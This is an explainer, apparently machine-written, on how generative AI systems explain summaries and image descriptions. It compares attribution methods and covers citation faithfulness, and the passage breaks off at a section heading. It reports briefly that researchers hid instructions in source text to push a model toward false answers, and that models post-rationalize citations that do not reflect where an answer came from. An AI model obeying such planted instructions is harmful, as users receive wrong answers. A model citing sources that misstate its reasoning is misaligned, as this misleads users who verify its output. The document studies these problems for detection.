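# Explanation features in generative AI that summarises text and describes images

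## What it means to explain a generated summary or image description

Generative AI models produce new text, images and other content. Two of their most common uses are summarising documents and describing photographs. Their output reads just as well when it is wrong as when it is right. For example, a summary can give a date that is not in the document, and a description can mention an object that is not in the picture. Researchers call such a statement a hallucination, meaning that the source text or image does not support it or, if the model had no source, that it is false.

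An explanation feature is anything a system shows, beyond the output itself, to help a user understand or check that output. Examples include a numbered citation after a sentence, an outline around an object in a photograph, a warning that a statement lacks support, and a few lines of model-generated text giving reasons or a degree of confidence.

Many researchers, and now some laws and standards, treat explanation features as a condition of trustworthiness. On this view, people should rely on a system's summaries or image descriptions only if they can see where an output came from and check it. This reasoning can fail because a feature may misreport where the output came from, and because people may miss errors even when the feature is accurate.

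### A constructed example

The following example is fictional. A town council's report has four sentences:

> (1) The council approved the bridge repair on 4 May. (2) The work will cost 2.4 million euros. (3) Traffic will be diverted for six weeks. (4) A vote on a second bridge was postponed.

A model summarises it and puts the number of the sentence it cites after a statement:

> The council approved repairs to two bridges (1). The work will cost 2.4 million euros (2). Traffic will be diverted for six weeks.

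The statement about the cost is correct and has the right citation. The statement about traffic is also correct but has no citation. The opening statement is wrong, since the council approved only one repair. The model probably wrongly combined sentence 4, which mentions a second bridge, with sentence 1. The citation makes the error harder to notice because it leads to a sentence about the council approving a bridge repair, which looks like confirmation at a glance.

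The example also includes a photograph of a man, a guitar and a chair. The model describes it as "A man with a guitar sits on a chair next to a dog", but there is no dog in the photograph.

### From tokens to statements

Before a language model processes the council's report, software splits the text into tokens, each a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Software similarly divides a photograph into a grid of small patches, and each patch enters the model as a token. The context is everything the model receives before it writes, which here means the report or photograph, the user's request, and any standing instructions from the provider.

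Nearly all such models are transformers, a type of neural network that Schneider (2024), in *Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI)*, a survey of the field, calls the de facto standard for language. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and, through a mechanism called attention, lets the numbers for one token take in information from the others. What comes out at the end is a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. After "The council approved repairs to", the token "the" might get 0.5 and "two" 0.3, while thousands of others share the rest. The system draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. In symbols, slightly condensed from Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *CONTEXTCITE*:

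$$r_i \sim p(\,\cdot \mid C, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1})$$

Here *C* is the context and *r<sub>i</sub>* is the *i*-th token of the output. No step in this loop compares a finished sentence with the source. A model may write out a check before it answers, but it generates that check with the same loop.

The probability of a whole statement is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it shrinks quickly with length. Twenty tokens at 0.5 each give about one in a million. Researchers therefore use the logarithm of the probability, which turns the product into a sum. They measure the influence of part of the input by how much this log-probability changes when that part is deleted. To use invented figures for the fictional council, suppose the model gives "two" a probability of 0.3 with the full report in its context, and 0.003 without sentence 4. The log-probability falls from about −1.2 to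 −5.8, a drop of 4.6, whereas deleting sentence 2 would hardly change it. Researchers call this procedure ablation, a term that also covers suppressing part of the input without deleting it, as *AtMan* (2023) does by manipulating attention.

### Many decisions instead of one

Most explainable AI methods date from when the typical model was a classifier, which assigns an input to a category. When a bank's model refuses a loan, for example, there is one decision to explain. A counterfactual explanation names a small change to the input that would have reversed that decision. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (Goethals, Provost and Sedoc, 2026) includes an example from earlier work, in which the applicant would have received the loan had the amount been $16,000 lower.

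Schneider notes that a yes-or-no label carries one bit of information, while a generated text or image carries thousands to millions, so the model has in effect made a decision about every aspect of the result. The council summary is tiny by comparison, but its reader can still ask about each of its three statements and why it leaves out the postponed vote. No explanation can cover everything, so Schneider would let the user choose what to explain, or use a method that selects whatever is most surprising or consequential.

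The loan method is not easy to apply to generated text. Goethals and colleagues point out that such text has no single value to flip, and that its input is a sequence in which order and grammar matter, whereas most older methods assume an unordered set of features. The result also depends on whether a deleted passage is replaced with nothing, a row of underscores or a paraphrase. Weisz, Muller and colleagues (2023), in *Toward General Design Principles for Generative AI Applications*, use the term "generative variability" to describe how the same request can produce several different outputs, some or all of them acceptable. Running the council summary again may produce "the bridge" from the same input. It therefore makes more sense to ask how a deletion changes the probability of a statement than whether the statement disappears.

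Goethals and colleagues reduce the output to a single decision by adding a classifier that rates it on one characteristic, such as toxicity or political leaning. This suits questions about tone but is less useful for checking a summary, where each statement needs a separate judgement.

### Cause, support and confidence

Someone who doubts the statement about two bridges may want to know what caused the model to write it, whether the source supports it, or how sure the model is. The research literature has not kept these questions tidily apart. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, reviewed 134 papers on text generation with evidence and found the three words of their title in overlapping and inconsistent use. (They also found that 96 per cent of the studies cite text, and that hardly any cite images.)

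*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) makes a useful distinction between two kinds of attribution. Corroborative attribution identifies the parts of a source that support a statement, whether or not the model used them. Contributive attribution identifies the parts of the input that caused the model to write the statement.

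There are several standards for deciding whether a source corroborates a statement. The strictest requires the same words to appear in the source, another requires the statement to paraphrase something there, and the most widely used is whether the statement logically follows from the source. "The work will cost 2.4 million euros" passes all three. "The council approved a bridge repair in May" fails the strictest but passes the most widely used, and "repairs to two bridges" fails all three. The result does not depend on the model, and would be the same if a clerk had written the summary by hand.

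Whether a source contributed to an output is a fact about the particular model that produced it. Worledge and colleagues first defined contribution for training data, as how the output would differ if the model had trained without a given document. In an appendix they sketched the version that matters for summaries, which is how the output would differ if a passage had been missing from the context. Cohen-Wang and colleagues built their method on that version. They describe a case very like the council's, in which a model misinterprets a fact. A corroborative method may find nothing, because nothing supports the model's statement, but a contributive method should lead to the fact that the model misread.

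| Statement | Probable cause | Support in the source | Citation shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| The council approved repairs to two bridges | Sentences 1 and 4 | None; sentence 1 covers one bridge only | Sentence 1 |
| The work will cost 2.4 million euros | Sentence 2 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 2 |
| Traffic will be diverted for six weeks | Sentence 3 | Sentence 3 | None |
| The man sits next to a dog | Some patch of the photograph, or habits from training | None | None |

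The dog example shows a limit of looking for causes in the input. If a dark patch under the chair led the model to mention a dog, a contributive method could find that patch. But the model may have mentioned a dog because its training pictures of men with guitars often included dogs. In that case, the method should find no responsible patch, and the user learns only that the cause lies outside the input.

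Each of the two kinds of attribution has its own term. A statement is *supported* if a reader of the source would agree that it follows from the source. An explanation is *faithful* if it shows what actually influenced the model. Much of the research on summarising uses "faithful" to mean "supported", which has caused a good deal of confusion. A citation can be faithful without supporting the statement, or support it without being faithful. For example, a citation to sentence 4 for the statement about two bridges would correctly show where the mistake came from, but it would not support the statement.

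The opposite case is harder to notice. A model may know an answer from its training, write it, and then cite a passage that happens to confirm it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalization in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, and found that up to 57 per cent of the citations in their experiment were unfaithful. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with better controls on a small open model. When they copied four words of the model's answer into a passage it had not cited, the citation moved to that passage for 9 to 15 per cent of the statements on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia. This shows citations following surface wording, from which we can infer that they did not record where the answer came from. An unfaithful citation does no harm to a reader who only wants to know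 whether a statement is true, provided the passage supports it, but it matters to anyone who takes the citation as a record of how the model works.

The probabilities inside the model are an unreliable measure of its confidence in a fact because they are probabilities of wording. "The work will cost 2.4 million euros" and "The repair will cost 2.4 million euros" split the probability between them, so each may score low even if nearly all the likely wordings give the same figure. A misreading may also score high, since a model that has mixed up two sentences may give the incorrect "two" a high probability. Schneider describes language models as "fluent but non-factual", though he also cites evidence that they have an imperfect ability to judge whether they can answer a question.

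### What the explanations are for

Schneider gives eight reasons why explanation matters more now that models generate content. Several concern society, such as the number of people who use the systems and the difficulty of assigning legal responsibility. Two concern individual users, who need to verify outputs because models hallucinate, and to adjust them because a generated text is usually a draft they want to adapt to a purpose. Corroborative attribution helps users verify outputs, while contributive attribution mostly helps them make adjustments. For example, a press officer who learns that sentence 4 produced an error can remove that sentence or reword her request.

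Schneider derives from this a requirement of verifiability, meaning that an explanation should help people verify the output with reasonable effort. Older surveys barely mention this requirement. An explanation that users have to take on trust can lead them to reject a right answer or accept a wrong one. When the model writes the explanation itself, the explanation can also contain hallucinations. Schneider argues all this from the literature, and deliberately leaves out how to evaluate explanations and how people use them. Much of the work since has addressed those two questions.

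Some researchers disagree about what an explanation is. Dehghani (2025), in *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE*, uses the technical sense, in which explaining an output means measuring how each part of the prompt influenced it. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), a survey, stresses that the right explanation depends on the audience and the situation. Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, go further and propose an "Explanatory AI" that would answer "Why does this make sense?" where older methods answered "How did the algorithm decide?" They drew their requirements partly from interviews with six nursing staff in German home care.

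The former answers the wrong question about a faulty summary, though one can see why a nurse would prefer it to a table of scores. A fluent model could explain sensibly why a council might repair two bridges at once. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes whether an explanation is plausible to its reader, useful for the reader's task, or faithful to the model. A persuasive explanation may still misstate how the model reached its output. Meske and colleagues themselves list the faithfulness of such explanations among the open problems of governance.

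Users seem to want help with checking. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 75 per cent reported doing it at least sometimes, and 25 per cent mentioned comparing the output with other sources. People were describing their own habits and probably overstate how much they check. Respondents disliked general warnings that AI makes mistakes, and many asked how they should check and how often the output is wrong. About 11 per cent said they check when a result looks suspicious, but people following that rule would miss the two bridges.

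*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) measures verifiability by how often a rater who sees an answer with the model's justification correctly judges whether the answer is right. The measure gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, and to cases the rater had judged correctly or incorrectly from the answer alone, so chance is 0.5. Without this weighting, a rater who accepted every answer from a model that is right 90 per cent of the time would score 0.9.

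More accurate models did not produce more verifiable answers. Training raised one small model's accuracy on school arithmetic by as much as 56 percentage points but left its verifiability about the same. Across seven models, since overtaken by newer ones, the more accurate ones tended to score lower on verifiability, mainly because of their wrong answers. Most of the raters were language models, which agreed only moderately with 19 students in a validation study. The tasks were mathematics and factual questions, so the result may not transfer to summaries. Adding information from outside the original answer, such as the result of a separate fact-check, helped, but rewording the justifications or adding calibrated expressions of confidence did not.

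## Finding which parts of the input produced an output

The simplest form of ablation is leave-one-out, which deletes the sentences of the council's report one at a time. Testing four sentences takes four extra runs of the model, but testing a long report token by token takes thousands. Deletion can also leave broken text, in which case part of the drop in probability comes from the damage rather than the missing content.

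Methods that need less computation already existed. A gradient measures how strongly the output's probability responds to a tiny change in the numbers that represent an input token, and one backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all tokens. That pass needs the stored intermediate results of every layer, which according to *AtMan* takes almost twice the memory of an ordinary run. Attention methods use the weights that the model already computes when tokens take in information from one another. One such method, rollout, combines these weights linearly along the paths from layer to layer, according to *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022). By default, rollout does not use the output, so its map is the same whether the user asks about "bridges" or "euros". A method by Hila Chefer and colleagues combines attention with gradients,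 which makes the map depend on the output but again requires the extra memory.

### Turning down the attention to one token

AtMan, short for "attention manipulation", is a softened form of leave-one-out. It keeps every token in place and reduces the attention one token receives from the rest of the text.

In each layer, a transformer computes a score *h<sub>k,i</sub>* for how much token *k* should take from token *i*. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

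$$a_{k,i} = \frac{e^{h_{k,i}}}{\sum_j e^{h_{k,j}}}$$

Each layer contains several such computations side by side, known as attention heads. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on the input and the output it wrote, and record the loss *L*, which is the negative log-probability of the output, averaged over its tokens.
2. Pick an input token *i* and multiply every score *h<sub>k,i</sub>* by (1 − *f*), in all heads of all layers. With *f* = 0.9, the value used throughout the paper, each score shrinks to a tenth.
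3. Run the model again and record the new loss *L<sub>−i</sub>*.
4. Take *L<sub>−i</sub>* − *L* as the influence of token *i*, and repeat for the next token.

*AtMan* gives the example prompt "Ben likes to eat burgers and", which the model completes with "fries". The original loss is 1.72, which corresponds to a probability of about 18 per cent. Suppressing "burgers" gives the highest score of any word, 14.2. The paper and its published code define a token's score as the change in log-probability, which would make the new loss 15.9. But the paper also uses "score" for the original loss, so 14.2 may instead be the new loss, a change of 12.5. In either case, the probability of "fries" falls below one in a million.

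A negative *f* amplifies a token instead, which can shift the output towards that token's meaning. Scientific American's *New Tool Reveals How AI Makes Decisions* describes a prompt about Lucas, who likes soccer and maths and has been working on something for years. The model first filled the gap with "my degree in computer science", but with more attention on "soccer" it wrote "the soccer field".

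Part of the input can also have a negative influence, which means it makes the output less likely. *Explainability*, a documentation page by Aleph Alpha, whose researchers developed AtMan with German universities, gives an example in which the model completes a prompt with "pizza". The word "French" has the largest influence in the prompt, but it makes "pizza" less likely.

Scaling a token's attention score is not the same as removing the token. Multiplying a score of 4 by 0.1 reduces it to 0.4 and lowers its raw weight before normalisation from 54.6 to 1.5. But attention scores can be negative, and the same multiplication raises a score of −4 to −0.4 and its raw weight from 0.02 to 0.67. In a head that gave the token little attention, "suppression" therefore increases that attention. Even a token with a score of zero receives some attention, as an appendix to *AtMan* points out. *AtMan*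 also tests subtracting from the score, which avoids the increase but did slightly worse in combination with the treatment of images described below. Masking tokens completely did worse as well. These comparisons used human labels, so they show which version best highlights what people would highlight, but they don't measure how closely AtMan's scores match the effect of actually removing a token.

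### Suppressing similar image patches together

Single-token suppression often fails on photographs because the information about an object is spread over many patches. The guitar in the fictional photograph might cover six patches. Suppressing any one of them leaves five that still show a guitar, so the loss hardly changes and all six look unimportant.

AtMan therefore suppresses a patch together with the patches that resemble it. It measures resemblance by the cosine similarity between the lists of numbers that represent the patches when they enter the model. This is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. If a patch has a similarity *s* of at least 0.7 to the chosen patch, AtMan multiplies its attention scores by (1 − *fs*). When *f* is 0.9, a patch with a similarity of 1 keeps a tenth of its score, one with 0.8 keeps 28 per cent, and one with 0.6 is unaffected.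 AtMan calculates the similarities once and applies the same factors in every layer.

This produced much better maps in the paper's tests, but it makes the map less specific. If the guitar and chair in the fictional example are both brown wood and their patches score above 0.7, AtMan turns them down together, so the map cannot show which of the two led to the word "guitar".

For text, AtMan can treat a passage as a unit. The researchers split an employment contract of around 500 tokens into about 50 pieces and needed only 50 runs to find the piece that gave the hourly wage. When they asked which country the contract was based on, AtMan highlighted the piece naming the state of Michigan, although the answer was "United States".

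### What the tests of AtMan measured

*AtMan* reports two main comparisons with gradient methods. One tested the open language model GPT-J on SQuAD, a large set of questions about paragraphs in which people had marked the words that contain the answer. The other tested the image-and-text model MAGMA on 27,871 photographs from OpenImages in which people had outlined the objects. Precision is the share of the total highlighting that falls inside what people had marked.

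| Method | Precision on SQuAD | Precision on OpenImages |
|---|---|---|
| AtMan | 73.7 | 65.5 |
| Chefer (attention and gradients) | 72.7 | 58.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 49.5 | 60.5 |
| Input × gradient | 51.7 | 59.1 |
| GradCAM (gradients, images only) | – | 55.2 |
| Attention rollout | 23.1 | 43.6 |

AtMan's lead on text is one point, and Chefer's method had slightly better recall there. Its lead on images is larger, but every method's precision score looks better than it should because the outlined objects cover 56 per cent of the picture on average. A map that highlighted all patches equally would have a precision of about 56. AtMan is roughly ten points above that, and GradCAM is just below it. Recall on images was low for every method (15.7 for AtMan, 11.7 for the next best), so the highlighting was strong on only a small part of each object. In the paper's picture of a panda, for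 instance, it was mostly on the face.

AtMan's clearer advantage was memory. On a graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, it needed little more than an ordinary run of the model, while Chefer's method needed more than double and ran out of memory on larger models and longer inputs. In the example scripts published with the code, AtMan needs a single gaming card and Chefer's method needs a data-centre card. But AtMan was slower, taking one to three seconds of computation to explain an image of 144 patches, about ten times as long as Chefer's method, although its runs are independent and can go in parallel. AtMan has also lost its lead in quality. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) recounts a comparison in which AttnLRP, a method that passes the output's score backward through the layers and divides it among the inputs at each step,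 did better than AtMan and a range of attention and gradient methods.

Neither of the two main tests shows that AtMan's highlights are faithful, because both compare them with what people marked. If a model wrote "guitar" because of the position of the man's arms, a faithful map would highlight the arms and score poorly, while a program that located guitars without using the model at all would score very well. The researchers chose tasks of plain recall, where a model that answers correctly has probably used the same evidence as a person would, which is a reasonable assumption but one the tests do not verify. Precision fell slightly, from 65.5 to 63.6, when they went from a MAGMA model with 6 billion parameters to one with 30 billion, and they do not expect agreement with human labels to grow with model size.

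### Deleting random sets of sentences

Testing faithfulness requires running the model again without the parts of the input that the method highlighted and checking whether the original output becomes less likely. Cohen-Wang and colleagues based both their method, ContextCite, and its evaluation on this idea.

ContextCite works on sentences. It draws a random subset of them, keeping each with a probability of one half, and computes how probable the original statement is when the model sees only that subset. The model does not write a new summary. It only assigns a probability to the old one. After a few dozen such runs, ContextCite fits a linear formula:

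$$\log\frac{p(v)}{1-p(v)} \approx b + w_1v_1 + w_2v_2 + \dots + w_dv_d$$

Here *v<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if sentence *i* was present and 0 if not, *p*(*v*) is the probability of the statement, and the weight *w<sub>i</sub>* becomes the score of sentence *i*. The left-hand side is the logit of the probability. The logit can take any value, so a linear formula can model it without predicting probabilities below 0 or above 1. In the invented figures for the council, deleting sentence 4 cut the probability of "two" from 0.3 to 0.003. This lowers the logit from −0.8 to −5.8, so sentence 4 would get a weight of about 5 if the effects of the sentences add together.

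The fit is also sparse, meaning that the fitting procedure (LASSO) penalises large weights and sets most of them to exactly zero. This reduces the number of runs the method needs. An ordinary linear fit with 98 unknown weights needs at least 98 runs, but Cohen-Wang and colleagues used 32 to explain an answer about the weather in Antarctica, drawn from a source of 98 sentences. A sparse fit works because only a few source sentences matter for most statements. In the Antarctic case there were two, and when the researchers plotted the results of many random deletions, the points fell into four clusters, one for each combination of the two sentences being present or deleted.

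The ContextCite paper measures the quality of sentence scores in two ways. The top-*k* log-probability drop is how far the log-probability of the statement falls when the *k* highest-scoring sentences are removed, and a larger fall is better. The linear datamodeling score tests how well the scores predict the effect of removing random sets of sentences. Each prediction is the sum of the scores of the sentences that remain, and the measure is 1 when the predictions are in the same order as the actual probabilities. On question answering and news summaries, with two small open models, ContextCite with 32 runs matched or beat gradients, average attention, similarity of meaning and leave-one-out. Attention came close on one model, Llama-3-8B, but did badly on the other, Phi-3-mini, so a user could not know in advance whether to trust it.

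A later test broadly confirms this. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, ran ContextCite on three models and the same three sets of tasks, and got linear datamodeling scores between 0.77 and 0.97. But AttriBoT, a fast approximation of leave-one-out, was sometimes much better at finding the single most influential passage. On news summaries by Qwen3-8B, removing AttriBoT's top passage lowered the log-probability by 105, compared with 52 for ContextCite's. Trinh and colleagues point out that each measure favours the method that resembles it, since leave-one-out removes one passage at a time and ContextCite learns to predict the effect of random removals.

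A linear formula handles repeated information poorly. If two sentences of a report both give the cost, the output changes only when both are deleted, so leave-one-out would score each at zero. ContextCite would detect the effect, since about a quarter of its random subsets lack both sentences, but it can only divide the credit between them.

### Influence that passes through earlier words

ContextCite scores a statement given everything the model wrote before it, so the score can miss influence that came through earlier words. Once the model has written "The council approved repairs to two", the next word is almost certain to be "bridges" with or without sentence 4, because sentence 4 already influenced the choice of "two". Someone who asked only about the word "bridges" would find little influence from sentence 4 and might conclude that it was harmless.

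*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) calls this the self-attribution fallacy. In its example, the French word "noir" in an output gets its meaning from "black" in the prompt, yet an attribution score may point to the French words just before it. That score correctly describes how the model predicted the next token, but it doesn't show the user which part of the prompt was responsible. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) addresses this by recording how much each generated token depends on every token before it, then tracing the influence of the earlier generated words back to the prompt. Sentence 4 would then get the credit that had gone to "two". For the council summary, a simpler precaution is to ask about the whole statement, which includes the word where the error entered.

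### Learning which attention heads to trust

Thirty-two extra runs for each statement is still a lot for a product that writes millions of summaries. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, returned to attention weights, which need no extra runs, and argued that they were so unreliable because averaging over all heads mixes useful ones with useless ones. They gave a small model a report of an American football game and asked for the length of a player's shortest field goal. One head in layer 19 attended to the figures 27, 21 and 25, the lengths of his three field goals, while heads in other layers attended to parts of the text with no apparent connection to the answer.

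The AT2 method learns one coefficient for each attention head. To score a sentence, it multiplies the attention the sentence receives from each head by that head's coefficient and adds up the results. To find the coefficients, the researchers removed random parts of each of 2,000 example inputs 32 times, and adjusted the coefficients until the scores predicted the effects of the removals. This takes about 64,000 runs, but is done only once for each model. After that, scoring a new statement takes less than half the time of a single run.

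AT2 performed about as well as using many removals to fit a new formula for each example, and consistently better than gradients or average attention. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked nearly as well as those learned from the task at hand. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also applied AT2 to a model that writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers, to find which steps influenced the answer. Because AT2 is both trained and evaluated using removals, these results show that it is a substitute for removal that takes less computation, and any weakness of removal as a definition of influence also applies to AT2.

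### How few runs can be enough

None of these shortcuts comes with a guarantee. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) proves how many model calls are enough to estimate every leave-one-out effect, and that no algorithm of the same kind can do this with substantially fewer.

They replace deletion with a dial *w<sub>i</sub>* for each token, where 0 leaves the token alone, 1 deletes it, and values in between reduce the attention it receives. The log-probability of the output is then a smooth function *φ* of all the dials, and one can expand it around the full prompt as a Taylor series. For the deletion of token *i* alone:

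$$\phi(e_i) = \phi(0) + \partial_i\phi(0) + \text{terms of degree 2 and higher}$$

One backward pass gives the first two terms exactly for every token. The higher terms are harder, because a full table of the third-degree terms for *n* tokens has *n*³ entries. To avoid writing out the table, the algorithm turns all the dials at once in a random direction and computes how the gradient changes along that direction. A single call then gives a rough estimate of the higher terms for every token. The algorithm repeats this with other random directions, discards the extreme values and averages the rest. Finally, it finds the few tokens with the least certain estimates and computes their effects exactly.

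The guarantee depends on an assumption called stability. If *T*<sup>(*r*)</sup> is the table of terms of degree *r*, its overall size must satisfy

$$\lVert T^{(r)}\rVert_F \le \frac{\alpha(B)}{B^r}\quad\text{for every } B > 0,$$

where *α*(*B*) does not depend on the degree *r*. In words, the high-degree terms, which describe how many tokens act in combination, must shrink very fast. For the simplest version of the result, *α* must not grow with the length of the prompt either. Under this assumption, the algorithm estimates all the effects to within an error proportional to *ε*, with a probability of 99 per cent, using a number of calls on the order of

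$$\frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}{\varepsilon}.$$

This expression does not include the prompt's length. Directly adapting earlier work would have needed on the order of log(*n*)/*ε*² calls, ignoring smaller factors.

The matching lower bound uses a simple kind of function, *φ*(*w*) = *w*<sup>⊤</sup>*Aw*, for which the leave-one-out effects are the diagonal entries of the matrix *A*. Each call reveals only the product of *A* with one or two vectors, and Liaw and colleagues show that the diagonal cannot be recovered accurately from fewer products. The bound covers algorithms that can query the model for outputs, gradients and their derivatives, but does not apply to an algorithm that can freely examine the network's internal structure.

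It is not yet clear how useful the method is in practice. With the settings in the proof, an error of 0.01 requires tens of thousands of model calls, so the method is guaranteed to need fewer calls than plain deletion only for very long prompts. Each call also takes more computation than an ordinary run. Liaw and colleagues tested one prompt of twelve short passages on a model with a billion parameters, and they say that deleting each passage may well be faster in that setting. They computed exactly the effect of the one passage that contained the answer and used the random directions for the other eleven. The terms shrank over the four degrees they measured, which is consistent with stability but far from establishing it for large models and long documents.

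### What access each method needs

The methods differ in how much of the model they have to reach, and this decides who can use them.

| Method | Extra computation for each explanation | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|
| AtMan | One run per token or passage | Changing attention scores in every layer |
| Gradient methods | At least one backward pass, with much more memory | All weights and intermediate results |
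| ContextCite | 32 runs or more | The probability of a given text under an altered input |
| AT2 | Less than half a run, after about 64,000 runs once per model | Attention weights, or the internal states from which to compute them |
| Sketching | A number of calls that does not depend on prompt length | Gradients and higher derivatives |

ContextCite needs the least access to the model because it uses only the probabilities the model returns. The other methods require the model's weights, so only the provider, or someone using an open model, can run them. A customer who receives only the finished text cannot run any of these methods as designed.

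### Does a lack of influence reveal a hallucination?

Aleph Alpha recommends AtMan for detecting hallucinations. In an example from its documentation, a model answers a question from "world knowledge" instead of the text it was given. Because the text contributed nothing to the answer, Aleph Alpha concludes that the answer is a hallucination. It says one can assume that an answer is not a hallucination when the text has a strong positive influence on it.

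An example in *AtMan* shows a problem with the first half of this rule. The researchers gave a model the employment contract and asked how many wheels a bike has. The model correctly answered two, and no part of the contract stood out, since the contract has nothing to do with bikes. The rule would label this correct answer a hallucination. That label would concern the answer's origin, not its truth. One could still defend it, because the contract does not support the answer and a user who wanted only facts from the contract would welcome the warning.

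That defence doesn't work when the source does contain the fact. Suppose the council's report also mentioned that Paris is the capital of France, and the summary repeated it. Deleting that sentence from the report would barely lower the probability that the model produces the statement, because the model learned the fact in training. The rule would therefore flag a statement that the report supports. Cohen-Wang and colleagues noticed that a sentence that supports an answer may get a low score, and Trinh and colleagues later tested this systematically.

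The researchers needed to know what a model had learned, which is impossible to establish for most models, so they trained three open models further on cybersecurity documents and compared each model before and after. Each of their 1,987 test questions came with six passages, three from documents used in the additional training and three from documents left out of it. They applied four methods for finding which passages produced the output, including ContextCite. For the three methods based on the probability of the output, scores tended to fall after the training, although the passages were the same. The rankings of the passages also changed. Agreement between the rankings before and after training was between 0.34 and 0.56, on a scale that gives most weight to the top ranks and where 1 means the rankings are identical.

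Trinh and colleagues then adapted each method to label a passage as new to the model or already learned. Like Aleph Alpha's rule, the adapted methods assume that if removing a relevant passage hardly changes the output, the model already knew its content. The best method got 52 per cent of the labels right, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. AtMan was not among the four methods, but it also relies on making part of the input less available, which does not change what the model has learned.

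Whether the low scores are a fault depends on what they are meant to measure. If influence means the effect of removing a piece of text, a redundant sentence has little influence and its low score is correct. Trinh and colleagues instead want a passage to get credit whenever its content helps to answer the question, even if the model could have found that content elsewhere. A user checking a summary wants something closer to this. For that user, a low score could mean at least two things, that the source is irrelevant or that it repeats information the model already had, and the score alone doesn't show which.

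The second half of the rule fails on the statement about two bridges. Sentence 4 had a strong positive influence on "two", which caused the error, so the rule would accept the statement as sound. Context can also have a very strong influence on a false answer when someone deliberately manipulates it. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid instructions in a source to make a model give a false or unwanted answer, the hidden instruction was the most influential sentence more than 95 per cent of the time, which is useful for finding such attacks.

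In Scientific American, Patrick Schramowski, one of AtMan's developers, gave the more cautious advice to check results thoroughly if the input had little influence on them. This is sensible for finding additions such as the dog in the fictional photograph, as long as people don't skip the check when the influence is strong. The same article goes further and suggests that AtMan lets users quickly check whether a summary is correct, which is true for invented material but not for misread material.

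Influence scores are more useful when combined with a check of whether the sentences support the statement. Cohen-Wang and colleagues showed the model only the sentences with the highest scores and asked it whether the statement was correct. On two sets of 1,000 questions, this separated right answers from wrong ones substantially better than showing the model the whole context. In the council example, the tool would show sentences 1 and 4 next to the statement about two bridges. A reader who sees "approved the bridge repair" beside "a vote on a second bridge was postponed" has a good chance of spotting what went wrong, much better than with the citation to sentence 1 alone.

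### Searching the training text

Tracing the input cannot show what a model learned in training. AtMan can show that "burgers" led to "fries", but not, as Scientific American puts it, how the model knows that people often eat the two together. The classical tool for tracing an output to training data is the influence function, which uses gradients to estimate how the output would change without a particular training example. It works on a small scale, but requires too much computation for models trained on trillions of tokens.

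*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) addresses a simpler question that a computer can answer in seconds, namely which word sequences in the output also occur verbatim in the training data. The system works with the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, whose training data is public. The largest model's training data contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

OLMoTrace uses an index because scanning so much text for every possible phrase would take far too long. The index lists every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow it. To find the longest match that begins at a given word of the output, the program looks up where the output from that word onward would fall in the list. The longest match must be at one of the two neighbouring entries, so a single lookup is enough, and lookups for all the words can run in parallel. The program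 then keeps the longest and most unusual matches (about 23 for a typical answer of 458 tokens), fetches up to ten documents for each, and sorts the documents by how closely their vocabulary fits the whole conversation. The search takes 4.5 seconds on average.

In one example, a model wrote that the Space Needle in Seattle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", and OLMoTrace found the phrase in web pages that the user could open and judge. In another, part of a story in the style of Tolkien matched a piece of fan fiction. The documents OLMoTrace finds are often only loosely relevant. When the language model GPT-4o rated their relevance from 0 to 3, the top document scored 1.82 on average and the top five scored 1.50.

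Exact matching becomes less reliable when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens, which rarely contain a renamed variable. In snippets of more than 15 tokens, the new names split the text into short fragments that occur in many documents, and the true source no longer ranked first. Similarity search handles rewording better. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) presents a tool that shows a similarity search of OLMo's training text beside a heat map of the input, so users can look for an output's origins in both on one page.

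Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matching text they find as a cause of the output or as supporting evidence for it. The method also needs the complete training data, which most providers do not publish. If a provider applied the method to the description of the fictional photograph, the provider might find thousands of captions containing "next to a dog". That would show that the phrase is common in the training data, which could plausibly explain why the model described a dog that isn't in the photograph. To establish that those captions were responsible, someone would have to retrain the model without them and check whether the description still mentioned a dog.

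## How citations are attached to generated text

A citation such as the (1) in the council summary may come from the model itself or from a second program that runs after the model finishes. The reader cannot tell which, although the two make different kinds of errors. Most cited answers depend on retrieval, in which a search program picks passages from a large collection and puts them into the model's context with the question. Citations can then point only to passages that the search found.

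### Markers written by the model

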